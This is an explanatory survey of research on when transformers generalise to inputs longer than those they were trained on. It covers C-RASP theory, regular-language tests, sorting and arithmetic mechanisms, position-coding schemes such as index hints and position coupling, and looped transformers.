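Their proof uses equations in whole numbers. A row can encode a proposed solution by the number of times each letter occurs, and a C-RASP program can check the sums and products by comparing counts. This program and one that rejects every row agree on all rows shorter than the shortest one that encodes a solution. If a computer could calculate a limit on that length, it could decide whether any given equation has a solution by trying every row up to the limit. Yuri Matiyasevich's answer to Hilbert's tenth problem shows that no algorithm can decide this for all equations.

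This is a worst case, and simple tasks can need much shorter training strings. For the majority task, earlier work by Chen and colleagues found that programs with one level of counting need training strings no longer than roughly the square of the largest constant in the program.

A computable limit also exists for transformers that round to a fixed precision everywhere, including inside attention. These networks can count only up to a threshold, so they cannot solve majority at every length. The training length they need can grow exponentially with network size. For example, the rule "at least $2^{20}$ a's" is short, but it gives the same answer as a rule that always outputs "no" on every input of fewer than 1,048,576 letters.

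Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, consider the number of training strings as well as their length. For fixed-precision transformers without positional encoding, they show that with high probability

$$\text{error} \le \frac{\rho B}{N \cdot a_C(K)}$$

on random strings at least as long as those in training. *N* is the number of training strings, *K* their maximum length, and *B* a quantity that depends on the size of the networks and the confidence required. With *s* different symbols, $\rho$ is *s*/(*s* − 1). The threshold *C* also depends on the networks, and $a_C(K)$ is the probability of at least *C* successes in *K* attempts that each succeed with probability 1/*s*.

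When *K* is less than *C*, this probability is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. With four symbols and *C* = 10, the probability is about one in a million at *K* = 10 but more than a half at *K* = 40. Making the strings four times as long can therefore replace using 500,000 times as many of them.

One experiment by Henry and colleagues shows why training length matters. The network has to say whether all fifteen letters of an alphabet have appeared in a row. A random row of fifteen letters contains all of them about three times in a million, and a random row of sixty does so 78 per cent of the time, so a training set of short rows contains hardly any positive cases. In tests on rows five times as long as those in training, networks trained on longer rows needed substantially fewer examples. The constants in the bound are too large to give a usable training length for a real model.

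### Rows that a finite machine can check

Huang and colleagues tested their predictions on eight algorithmic problems and seventeen regular languages. A regular language is a set of rows of symbols that a machine with finitely many states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time, so these tasks are a form of state tracking. They trained transformers on lengths up to 50 and started the position numbers at random points, as Chang and Bisk did. They chose each network's settings by its performance up to length 100, so only lengths 101 to 150 provide an independent test.

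They found C-RASP programs for thirteen of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Transformers generalised to longer inputs on the thirteen and failed to on the four. One of the four failures was on a task that looks trivial, deciding whether the last letter other than e is a b. A recurrent network can do this by remembering one letter, but prefix counts do not show which letter came last.

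*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) later gave an exact test for whether a regular language has a program. The test is based on how each stretch of input changes the machine's state and how these changes combine. A language has a program exactly when the changes can be built up from those in bracket tasks with limited nesting. A computer can check this in time polynomial in the number of different changes.

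The test excludes any language whose changes include a non-trivial finite group, a set of changes that can each be undone by a change in the same set. Parity contains the smallest such group, since switching between "odd" and "even" twice restores the original state. Running sums modulo *m* contain larger ones. This fits the results of Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose transformers hardly ever beat chance on such sums at twice the training length.

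Two very similar languages can differ in whether they have a program. Rows made of the blocks ab and bbaa have one, but rows made of ab and aabb do not. In the second language, the a's are ahead by one both after "a" and after "aab", but another a may follow only in the first situation, and running counts cannot reliably separate the two in a long row. In the first language, every bbaa block has one b that puts the b's ahead by one and another that puts them ahead by two, so a program can count each kind of b and check that the two counts rise together.

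Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained transformers without positional encoding on 125 regular languages, again with rows of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on rows of up to 500. Accuracy stayed close to perfect well beyond the training length on languages with a program, but soon collapsed on the others. For each language, the researchers picked the settings that did best on the longest rows, then tried up to 1,000 random starting points to find five networks that were perfect at the training lengths, and plotted the best of the five. Since every language benefited from this search, the failures are stronger evidence than the successes. An ordinary training run may do much worse on a language that has a program.

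### Seven theories against trained networks

C-RASP is one of several theories about what transformers can do. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven such theories. They trained networks on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs up to size 256. They tried 27 configurations, combining three network sizes with nine ways of handling position, and trained each five times. They counted a task as carrying over to longer inputs if any single network scored above 90 per cent at every size. For most tasks, a score of 0 matched the result of always giving the best constant answer.

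| Theory | How it models a transformer or a task | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Programs that count over prefixes | 13 of 16 |
| Star-free | Each attention head selects one earlier token | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth with "and", "or" and "not" gates | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | The same circuits, with gates that test whether a weighted sum passes a threshold | 8 of 16 |
| MPC | Many machines that exchange limited messages in a few rounds | 8 of 16 |
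| BAPO | A limited amount of information passes from the start of the input to the rest | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | How often changing one bit changes the answer | 5 of 6 |

Ten of the sixteen tasks did not extend, so always predicting failure would have scored 10. C-RASP did modestly better, scoring 13. It was correct on eight of the nine tasks it predicted would fail and five of the seven it predicted would extend. TC⁰ scored low because it predicts success on almost every task. It is an upper limit on what transformers can compute, and trained transformers often fall short of it.

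Models generalised to longer inputs on the majority task, as C-RASP predicts. The theories in which attention selects only a few tokens wrongly predicted failure, because the task requires information from the whole input.

Parity failed, but C-RASP probably doesn't explain why. In a separate experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained a four-layer network on 65,536 examples, each eight bits long. Only 256 different rows of eight bits exist, so the network could have memorised them all, but it got only 50 to 59 per cent of its training examples right. A network that cannot fit such short rows has a learning problem, whether or not a program exists for longer ones. Sensitivity is a better explanation. Changing any bit of a row reverses its parity, but changes its majority only when the row is nearly tied. Hahn and Rofin had earlier found that solutions to tasks as sensitive as parity are hard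 to reach by training. More feedback may help, since the transformers of Ebrahimi and colleagues did learn sums modulo five on short rows, with an answer at every token and about two million examples.

In the bracket tests with one type of bracket and no limit on nesting, one network out of 135 generalised to 256 pairs. It had no positional encoding apart from a start token, much like the network that the C-RASP program describes. With nesting limited to four levels, no network generalised with either one or two types of bracket, although C-RASP has programs for both. A row of 256 pairs counted as correct only if the network listed the legal next symbols correctly at all 513 points. If errors were independent, a network could get only about one in 4,900 predictions wrong and still get 90 per cent of rows right.

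C-RASP's remaining wrong prediction was for one-hop retrieval, in which the network finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and returns the symbol after it. C-RASP predicts that this task will not carry over to longer inputs, but it did in 5 of the 27 configurations. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the error to C-RASP's equal attention to all tokens, which cannot single out a token by its content. They also prove that for some retrieval tasks, a C-RASP program must be exponentially larger than a single ordinary attention head.

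However, their test may overstate how far the retrieval extends. The rows used only four symbols and never repeated one immediately, so the most recent occurrence was on average four places back. It was more than 32 places back in fewer than one in 100,000 long rows, so a network that searched only the last 32 symbols would have passed at size 256.

### What changes with pretraining

The networks in these tests each learned one task from scratch. Altabaa and colleagues also gave the tasks to five pretrained models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning turned off. Each prompt described the task and gave three solved examples.

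At size 128, the pretrained models reliably solved only the tasks that require finding a single item, such as checking whether every bit is 1 or whether a list contains a certain link. On majority, they had some success with short rows but failed on longer ones, although small networks trained on the task had generalised to length 256. In a random row of 128 bits, the number of ones is within six of 64 about three quarters of the time, so a rough estimate is often not enough. The small networks could not learn the link task from final answers alone, even though the pretrained models solved it. Predictions from C-RASP matched 12 of the 17 outcomes for pretrained models, whereas predicting failure every time would have matched 15.

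With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128. The main exceptions were brackets and binary addition. The theories in the comparison apply only to a single pass, so these results do not contradict them.

Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, looked more closely at what pretraining changes. They gave Llama and Qwen models rows of 10 to 50 letters and digits, and asked them to copy the row or return the neighbour of a given symbol. C-RASP with position tests has programs for copying rows without repeats and for finding the neighbour of a symbol's first occurrence, but not for copying rows with repeats or finding the neighbour of the last occurrence. Direction does not affect whether a program exists.

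Direction mattered a great deal for the pretrained models. They were consistently better at returning the symbol to the right than the one to the left, and at copying forwards than backwards. The gap remained when the prompt contained only examples and no words such as "right" or "forward". They also copied short rows with repeats almost perfectly, although that task has no program, and did badly at finding the neighbour of a first occurrence, which has one. So the theory poorly predicts what a pretrained model does well when prompted on short inputs.

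The predicted limits appeared on longer texts. The models made occasional errors when copying meaningless Latin-like paragraphs of about 500 tokens. Nearly all the errors began just after a token that was followed by different tokens in different parts of the paragraph. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* found a similar weakness with repeated stretches of text.

Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. The gap between directions largely disappeared. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent on every task with a program and dropped on every task without one. In the longer retrieval tests, the researchers put all occurrences of the symbol in the first half of the row, so the model could not succeed by searching only nearby tokens. Under that condition, the ability to find the neighbour of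 the last occurrence did not carry over to longer inputs, unlike the one-hop retrieval of Altabaa and colleagues.

They traced the gap between directions to particular attention heads. Induction heads find an earlier copy of the current token and retrieve the token after that copy, while anti-induction heads retrieve the token before it. Switching off the induction heads ruined forward copying but hardly affected backward copying, and switching off the anti-induction heads did the reverse. Fine-tuning strengthened whichever heads the task needed, so it could bring out an ability that pretraining had left weak. However, it did not make this model generalise to longer inputs on the tasks without a program.

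## Different algorithms behind the same training score

Sorting has a short RASP-L program that works at any length, so the theory suggests that transformers should be able to sort longer lists than they trained on. Only some can, even among those with the same design and training data and a perfect score at the training length. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* that the random starting weights can determine which procedure a network learns.

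### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks to read sixteen different whole numbers, for example from 1 to 256, and write them out from smallest to largest. After writing 40, a network has to find the smallest number in the list that is greater than 40. One attention layer is enough for this in principle, but these networks had two, each with a single attention head, and no positional encoding. Every training step used 4,096 new random lists, so the networks could not succeed by memorising them. They soon scored 100 per cent, and training continued to 60,000 steps.

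Gatmiry and colleagues then switched off the second attention layer. Some networks still sorted essentially every list, while the others sorted almost none. The researchers call the first group single-stage and the second group, which needs both attention layers, two-stage. Only the two-stage networks could sort much longer lists almost perfectly, up to a list of every number in the range.

### Lists that training hardly ever contains

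The single-stage networks have a weakness even at the training length. They cannot sort sixteen consecutive numbers, such as 101 to 116 in a random order. Their perfect score hides this because random lists almost never look like that. If a list has *K* different numbers between 1 and *N*, the average gap between neighbours in sorted order is

$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

With numbers up to 256, the average gap is about 15 in a list of 16 numbers and 4 in a list of 64. In a list of all 256 numbers, every gap is one, which is the case the single-stage networks fail on.

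These networks have trouble with small gaps because their attention is spread too widely. Most of it usually goes to the next number, but some goes to slightly larger ones, and the rest of the network has to pick the right number from the blend. About 3.6 numbers receive noticeable attention at the training length, and 8.7 do at eight times that length. In the first layer of a two-stage network, the corresponding figures are only about 1.5 and 3.1.

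In many two-stage networks, the first layer can handle a gap of one by itself, and the second layer takes over for larger gaps. At intermediate gaps, the first layer seems to pass on an upper limit for the next number, which leaves the second layer a smaller range to search. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to a particular number, the second layer usually attended most to a number between the current one and the one they had chosen.

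The weakness depends on the length of the training lists and the network's design. On consecutive numbers, single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 got 89 per cent of positions right, and those trained on lists of 64 got every position right. Single-stage networks with two attention heads could also sort longer lists, so one attention layer can be enough, and the failure seems to come from relying on a single head.

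### When the simpler solution extends better

The result reverses when the task is to find the smallest of sixteen numbers between 1 and 4,096. Some networks again needed both attention layers and others needed only the first, but those that needed only the first did better on longer lists.

The two-stage networks went wrong when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. The single-stage networks handled these lists better but had more trouble with repeated numbers, which this task allows. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest a reason. Suppose the minimum has an attention score of $a_1$, and each of *n* copies of the next smallest number has a score of $a_2$. The minimum receives more attention than all the copies together only if

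$$e^{a_1} > n\,e^{a_2}, \quad \text{or} \quad a_1 - a_2 > \ln n$$

With ten copies, the scores have to differ by more than 2.3. A second layer may help the network separate them by that much.

In another task, the network makes change by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and a target of 18, it should write the remainders 6, 1 and 0. Networks that relied more on the second layer tended to do better with larger sets of coins, though this pattern was weaker than in sorting.

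So neither the simpler solution nor the more complex one reliably generalises to longer inputs. Whether a solution does depends on which rare cases it gets wrong and whether those cases are more common in longer inputs.

### Shortcuts in state tracking

A six-layer transformer cannot update a state sixteen times in a row in a single pass. But it can add sixteen numbers modulo five in four rounds, by adding them in pairs, then adding the pair totals in pairs, and so on. In an earlier paper, *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that transformers track the states of finite-state machines (automata) at familiar lengths by similar parallel methods, which can be shortcuts. A row of 17 numbers needs a fifth round, which training on rows of up to sixteen would never have required.

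Liu's result helps to explain why the transformers of Ebrahimi and colleagues seemed to learn each length separately, while LSTMs shared what they learned across lengths. The amount of training data each design needed shows this difference. The table gives the fewest examples that were enough for each design to learn sums modulo five in rows of up to ten numbers, using the answer format that suited it. The transformer wrote the partial sums after reading the row, and the LSTM gave a partial sum at each number.

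| Rows in training | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Ten numbers only, and tested only on these | 30 | 70 |
| Two to ten numbers, mixed | about 1,100 | 107 |
| Two to ten numbers, using up the shorter rows first | about 2.4 million | 148 |

The transformer needed the fewest examples when every row had the same length. There are about 2.4 million different rows of two to nine numbers, so the last line of the table suggests that the transformer learned to handle rows of ten only once its training included some.

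By contrast, one recurrent network learned to add rows of up to twenty digits modulo ten from only 101 examples. It updates its state with a matrix chosen by each digit. The examples were given shortest first, and there are 100 possible pairs of digits, so most of the examples had just two digits. The network had learned how one digit changes the total and could apply this repeatedly.

The answer format can matter as much as the architecture. LSTMs that wrote the partial sums after reading the whole row did little better than chance on rows twice as long as those in training, unlike LSTMs that answered at every number. They had to recall the whole row from a single stored state. When training gave only the final total, the transformer could not learn sums modulo five in rows of ten. The LSTM learned them from about 700 examples, and with the largest training set it scored 0.93 on rows of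 twenty, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Heuristics and periodic codes in arithmetic

Researchers cannot retrain a large language model hundreds of times to see which procedures it might learn, so they have looked inside existing models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J. They concluded that the models do arithmetic by combining many narrow rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by following an algorithm or recalling answers from memory.

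Each rule belongs to a neuron, a single unit in one of the MLPs. For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of every answer in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. The model outputs the correct answer, 158, because many of these neurons raise its probability. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic, and 91 per cent of the most important ones fitted a recognisable rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems.

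Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more unified method. They studied how three models add numbers from 0 to 99 and found that the vector for a number *a* is well described by

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

In the models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, a number's vector encodes its position along a line and on several circles, which work like dials that each return to their starting point after a fixed number of steps. To add 27 and 45, the model combines the two numbers' positions on each dial. On the ten-step dial, moving 5 steps from 7 gives 2, the last digit of the answer, and the hundred-step dial reaches 72. When the researchers replaced a number's vector with one built from these positions, the models still tended towards the right answer, so the positions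 capture much of what the models use for addition.

Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models does not explain their different conclusions. The two accounts may partly describe the same mechanism at different levels, since a neuron that responds to even numbers could be responding to the dial that repeats every two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not determine exactly how the models combine two dial positions, and Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic codes as only part of the mechanism.

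### What the two accounts predict for larger numbers

Rules about even numbers or last digits could carry over to larger numbers, but rules about ranges probably would not. A neuron that activates for results between 150 and 180 would not help with a result of 1,650, so the model would need new neurons for new ranges.

Periodic codes should likewise represent a number's last digits more reliably than its size. All four periods divide 100, so 72 and 172 have the same periodic code and differ only in their position on the line. That position is fairly imprecise. When Kantamneni and Tegmark simulated addition using only GPT-J's line, fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100 were correct, compared with more than 80 per cent for the model itself.

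GPT-J's errors fit this prediction, even with small numbers. More than 70 per cent of its wrong numerical answers were exactly ten too high or too low. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that missed carries caused these errors. Its vectors for numbers also change abruptly at 100, which suggests that GPT-J does not represent all numbers in the same way.

Both studies used numbers that the models read as single tokens, which go up to about 1,000 in Llama 3 8B. Longer numbers span several tokens, so the model also has to combine digits and carry between them. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, which reads and writes one digit at a time, using sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it must work out each carry before it has written the digits to the right. Wen and colleagues define a carry potential

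$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. If the next two columns add up to 19 and 6 and nothing follows, $\Phi$ is 1.96 and the carry is 1.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates $\Phi$ with some random error and then rounds the estimate down. If so, most mistakes should be off by one and occur when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number, and they found this pattern. In the best fit, the error had a standard deviation of 0.05, so the model would estimate a true value of 1.96 as above 2 about one time in five and would almost never get the carry wrong at 1.5.

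This looks more like a general rule than a collection of cases, because the same steps apply to every column. But the estimate becomes less precise when there are more numbers to add. Its fitted standard deviation rose to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, even a value of 1.5 would give the wrong carry about 5 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues report that the error also increases with the number of digits. A model could therefore have the right procedure for addition and still fail on larger problems.

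The same explanation does not work for multiplication. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models nearly 17,000 problems with up to three digits in one number and four in the other. Gemma 4 E2B got 40 per cent right when both numbers had two digits but 2.6 per cent when both had three. The formula that Wen and colleagues used for addition predicted Qwen3.5-2B's error rates on two-digit problems less accurately than assuming a constant rate.

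When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave was still correctly odd or even 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 44 per cent by chance. In the highest columns, most errors were off by one. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks odd and even more reliably than the exact digit, as a periodic code would allow, but they did not look inside the model to check. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B did not show the effect. Qwen3.5-0.8B showed it only weakly, although it got more problems right than Qwen3.5-2B.

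### What could favour the general solution

The starting weights are easy to change. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave both layers starting weights of the same typical size, 0.01, 26 per cent of their sorting networks became two-stage. Raising the second layer's to 0.013 made all of them two-stage, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead made none of them two-stage. A researcher has to know which solution extends to longer lists before using this method, because the opposite choice of starting weights works better for the minimum task. Extra capacity also made the solution that fails on longer lists more likely. Every sorting network became two-stage when token vectors had 32 entries, but none did when they had 80.

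The training data can also favour one solution over another. Sorting networks trained on longer lists did better on small gaps but worse on very large ones, because long lists rarely contain large gaps. Training on a mix of short and long lists might protect against both problems, but Gatmiry and colleagues trained each network on lists of a single length.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every language model they examined, and even in how often each number occurs in ordinary text. These patterns do not guarantee that a linear readout can recover a number's last digit. The readout worked well on a transformer with 300 million parameters but did no better than chance on an LSTM trained on the same text, even though the LSTM's periodic pattern was stronger.

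Fu and colleagues then replaced each number in the text with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall. The transformer's vectors kept their periodic pattern, but the readout's accuracy fell to chance. The readout also became much worse at last digits when each training passage had at most two numbers. A usable code therefore depends on how numbers appear together and with other words. The optimiser, which adjusts the weights, also mattered. In networks that learned only addition, splitting long numbers into several tokens led to usable periodic codes, whereas with single-token numbers the result depended on the optimiser.

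Longer training is another possibility, because some networks show what is known as grokking. They first get only their training examples right, then much later, and often suddenly, get other examples right too. The standard example is adding two numbers modulo a fixed number, with some pairs kept out of training. Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer does this addition by placing the numbers on circles and adding angles, the method that Kantamneni and Tegmark later looked for in language models. This is good evidence that a network can replace a memorised table with a rule. But the test examples, like the training examples, add only two numbers, so the experiment does not show whether the network could add more than two.

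Gatmiry and colleagues continued training 775 of the sorting networks from 60,000 to 100,000 steps, and none switched between the single-stage and two-stage solutions. Sixteen stopped sorting correctly. Because these networks received new lists at every step, they had no memorised table to replace, so this is not quite a test of grokking.

Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B to see whether its method changed during training. The earliest version that was good at arithmetic, saved at 23,000 training steps, already relied on heuristics, and so did the version saved at 143,000. Ebrahimi and colleagues stopped each training run once the network had learned the task, so their transformers might have done better on longer rows with much more training. None of these experiments shows a late improvement on longer inputs.

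## Position codes, input formats and loops that extend arithmetic

Besides training networks for longer, researchers have tried changing the text a network reads, its position codes or the number of times it applies its layers. Much of this work studies the addition of long whole numbers. Such a change may help a network learn the rule of addition, or it may only write part of that rule into the input. In the second case, there is little reason to expect it to help with other tasks.

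### One sum, column by column

To add 653 and 49, we start with the units column, where 3 + 9 is 12, so the last digit of the answer is 2 and we carry 1. In the tens column, 5 + 4 + 1 is 10, so the next digit is 0 and we carry 1 again. In the hundreds column, 6 + 1 is 7, so the answer is 702.

A model that writes the sum 702 from left to right has to produce the 7 first, although the 7 depends on the carries from the other two columns. Writing the answer in reverse, as 207, removes this difficulty. Cho, Cha and colleagues explain in *Position Coupling* (2024) that the model can then work out each carry from the column it has just finished. Two digits that add up to 10 or more always produce a carry. Two digits that add up to 9 produce a carry only if one came in, and then the answer digit in that column is 0. The model therefore needs only five digits at each step, two from the current column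 and three from the previous one, however long the numbers are.

The model still has to find those digits. Suppose the two numbers being added have *n* digits each, and they and the answer are all written in reverse, as in "356+940=207". When the model writes an answer digit, the matching digit of the second number is *n* tokens before the latest token, and the matching digit of the first number is 2*n* + 1 tokens before it. Adding numbers of up to 30 digits never requires looking back more than 61 tokens, but adding 100-digit numbers requires looking back 100 and 201 tokens.

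Encoding distances instead of absolute positions does not solve this. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) describes networks that learned to return the token three places back in rows of up to 16 tokens. On rows of 48, the network with rotary encoding was always right. The one with learned absolute positions scored 37 per cent, close to the share of positions covered in training, which was a third. The distance in that task is always three, whereas in addition it grows with the length of the numbers.

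Errors in trained networks also suggest that matching digits is the main problem. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) examined networks trained on sums of up to 10 digits. On 11-digit sums, the networks often summed digits next to the ones they should have used. In a separate check, errors were about equally common with and without carries.

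### Labels in the text

In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues, who proposed the RASP-L conjecture, introduced index hints, which are letters that mark each digit's place. With these hints, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes "a4b2+a3b9=a8b1". The network finds the tens digits by matching the letter a and copying the digit after it, as induction heads do.

Zhou and colleagues combined index hints with reversed digits and two changes to the position encoding. The first was FIRE, an encoding that roughly divides the logarithm of a distance by the logarithm of the current position, so that distances in longer inputs still give values between 0 and 1. The second was to number the tokens in training with random increasing numbers from a range larger than the test would need. After training on sums of up to 40 digits, the best of ten networks got more than 98 per cent of 100-digit sums right. Without the hints,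 no encoding they tried extended to longer sums, and FIRE did poorly even at 40 digits.

The result depended heavily on chance. Ten networks trained on the same data in the same order, but with different starting weights, were all perfect on sums of familiar lengths but varied widely on longer ones. Changing only the order of the training data also made a large difference. Larger networks were no more consistent, and a network with 5 million parameters did better on 100-digit sums than one with 268 million. The sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues showed a similar dependence on starting weights.

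Cho and colleagues tested index hints in their own code, training networks on up to 30 digits. The networks did not generalise past 50 digits and failed completely from 70. These results are medians, which are lower than the best of ten runs would be. The hints also double the length of the text, and the network has to write them in its answer.

Index hints mark which digits belong in the same column, but the network still does the arithmetic. Someone who already knows how columns work has to insert the hints.

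### Codes for place value

Later in 2024, two groups independently moved this information from the text into the position codes. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, introduced Abacus Embeddings, which encode each digit's position within its number. The numbers are written in reverse, so the units digit always comes first, the tens digit second, and so on. During training, the position count starts at a random value from 1 to 100, so the network is trained on codes up to about 120 even though no number has more than 20 digits.

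McLeish and colleagues trained networks on numbers of up to 20 digits. The networks reached 99 per cent accuracy on 100-digit sums and could handle 120 digits, six times the training length. McLeish and colleagues reported averages of three runs and described their training as fairly consistent. As in Chang and Bisk's experiments, the designer has to fix the range of position codes before training, which limits how long the numbers can be.

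Cho and colleagues' position coupling gives digits of the same place value the same position number in both addends and the answer. These position numbers start at an arbitrary value. The table shows 653 + 049 = 0702 with only the answer reversed.

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
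| Coupled position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The three units digits, 3, 9 and 2, all have position 8, so the network no longer has to calculate a distance that depends on the length of the numbers. The next table compares how far networks extended arithmetic with index hints and with coupling.

| Longest sum in training | Longest sum solved with index hints and FIRE | Longest sum solved with position coupling |
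|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 | 70 |
| 20 digits | 25 | 135 |
| 30 digits | 45 | 200, the longest tested |
| 40 digits | 100, the longest tested | 200, the longest tested |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. For coupling, a length counts as solved if the median network got more than 95 per cent of sums right. Cho and colleagues also used the loss on 200-digit sums, the longest they tested, to choose which saved version of each network to test.

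There is good evidence that these networks learn the column step as a rule. In a one-layer network, Cho and colleagues found one attention operation that picked out the two digits of the current column and another that picked out the three tokens needed for the carry. They also proved that a one-layer transformer with coupled positions and *d* entries per vector can add numbers with up to

$$2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2$$

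digits, which is more than a million for *d* = 57. But the network does not have to discover which digits form a column. When Cho and colleagues used random starting positions without coupling, networks extended poorly, so familiarity with all the position codes was not enough.

Results on other tasks also depend heavily on the information the designer supplies. McLeish and colleagues trained networks to sort up to ten numbers of up to ten digits each. Replacing FIRE with Abacus Embeddings raised accuracy from 55 to 69 per cent on lists with numbers of up to 30 digits, but lowered it from 21 to 10 per cent on lists of up to 30 numbers. The codes mark a digit's place within a number, so they help with longer numbers but not with longer lists. In multiplication, they brought accuracy close to perfect within the training range of 15 digits. They worked better for subtraction, as networks trained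 on both addition and subtraction extended both operations beyond the training range.

Position coupling also works for some other tasks, but each needs its own scheme. Cho and colleagues designed one for multiplying a long number by a two-digit number, and another, with row and column codes, for counting the mines next to each square of a Minesweeper board. Networks trained on boards up to nine squares wide were right on nearly 90 per cent of boards 14 squares wide. Cho and colleagues leave open how to couple positions when a task's structure is hidden, as it usually is in ordinary language.

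### From two numbers to thirty

To handle sums that contain more numbers than any in training, Cho, Cha and colleagues used another set of codes in addition to place codes in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (October 2024). These codes show which number a digit belongs to. They also had the network write the running total after each number, starting from 0, with the digits reversed. For 57 + 48 + 96, it writes 000, 750, 501 and 102, which represent 0, 57, 105 and 201.

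With the running totals, each step adds only two numbers. Without them, the network has to attend to one digit from every number at once, and accuracy was close to zero outside the training range. The networks trained on sums of two to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. The best design, with two layers, had a median accuracy of at least 90 per cent for every combination of count and length up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. The largest of these sums requires 1,023 correct tokens in a row.

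Running totals alone were not enough. Networks that wrote the same steps but used FIRE or no position encoding failed to add 13 numbers of 13 digits each. Multiplication needed a third set of position codes and a more elaborate layout. With these, the method extended from ten digits by ten to 20 digits by 15, with a median accuracy of at least 79 per cent. This range is impressive, but the designer specified both the order of the steps and where the network should look at each one.

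### Repeating the same layers

Place codes do not change how many steps a network can carry out in a single pass. In 999 + 1, a carry passes through every column, and longer numbers can have longer chains of carries. A looped transformer can take more steps because it applies the same block of layers a variable number of times:

$$H^{(t)} = \text{Block}\left(H^{(t-1)} + H^{(0)}\right), \qquad t = 1, \dots, K$$

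$H^{(0)}$ contains the token vectors and $H^{(t)}$ the vectors after *t* loops. Adding $H^{(0)}$ in each loop keeps the original input available. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), the number of loops *K* equals the length of the problem. After training on problems shorter than 20, the looped networks generalised to longer problems than ordinary transformers did on parity, copying and binary addition, among other tasks.

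McLeish and colleagues combined loops with place codes. Adding loops and feeding the input back in at every layer raised accuracy on longer sums of up to 100 digits from 92.9 to 99.1 per cent.

Looped networks without position codes are much less reliable, as Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) found in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*. They trained such networks on problems of length below 20 and tested them at lengths from 20 to 60. The tasks were binary addition, a bracket task, copying, and listing the distinct symbols in a sequence in order of first appearance. They used 32 random seeds for addition and 18 for each of the other tasks.

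The experiments compared four ways to set the number of loops in training: always 20, equal to the problem's length, the length plus or minus a random number up to five, and a learned choice. In the learned version, a small extra component assigns a probability to each number of loops and gets a higher reward when the answer is better. The table gives the average percentage of longer problems solved. The figures in brackets count a problem as solved if any number of loops in the tested range gave the right answer, although identifying that number requires already knowing the answer.

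| Loops in training | Binary addition | Brackets | Different symbols | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 17.8 (34.2) | 51.8 (84.6) | 24.4 (66.1) | 33.0 (62.3) |
| Equal to length | 14.3 (22.1) | 34.2 (66.6) | 64.5 (78.5) | 43.8 (68.7) |
| Length, varied by up to five | 29.6 (30.9) | 85.4 (88.2) | 68.8 (73.2) | 54.4 (55.9) |
| Learned | 39.2 (45.0) | 93.2 (97.5) | 77.5 (82.8) | 41.3 (43.2) |

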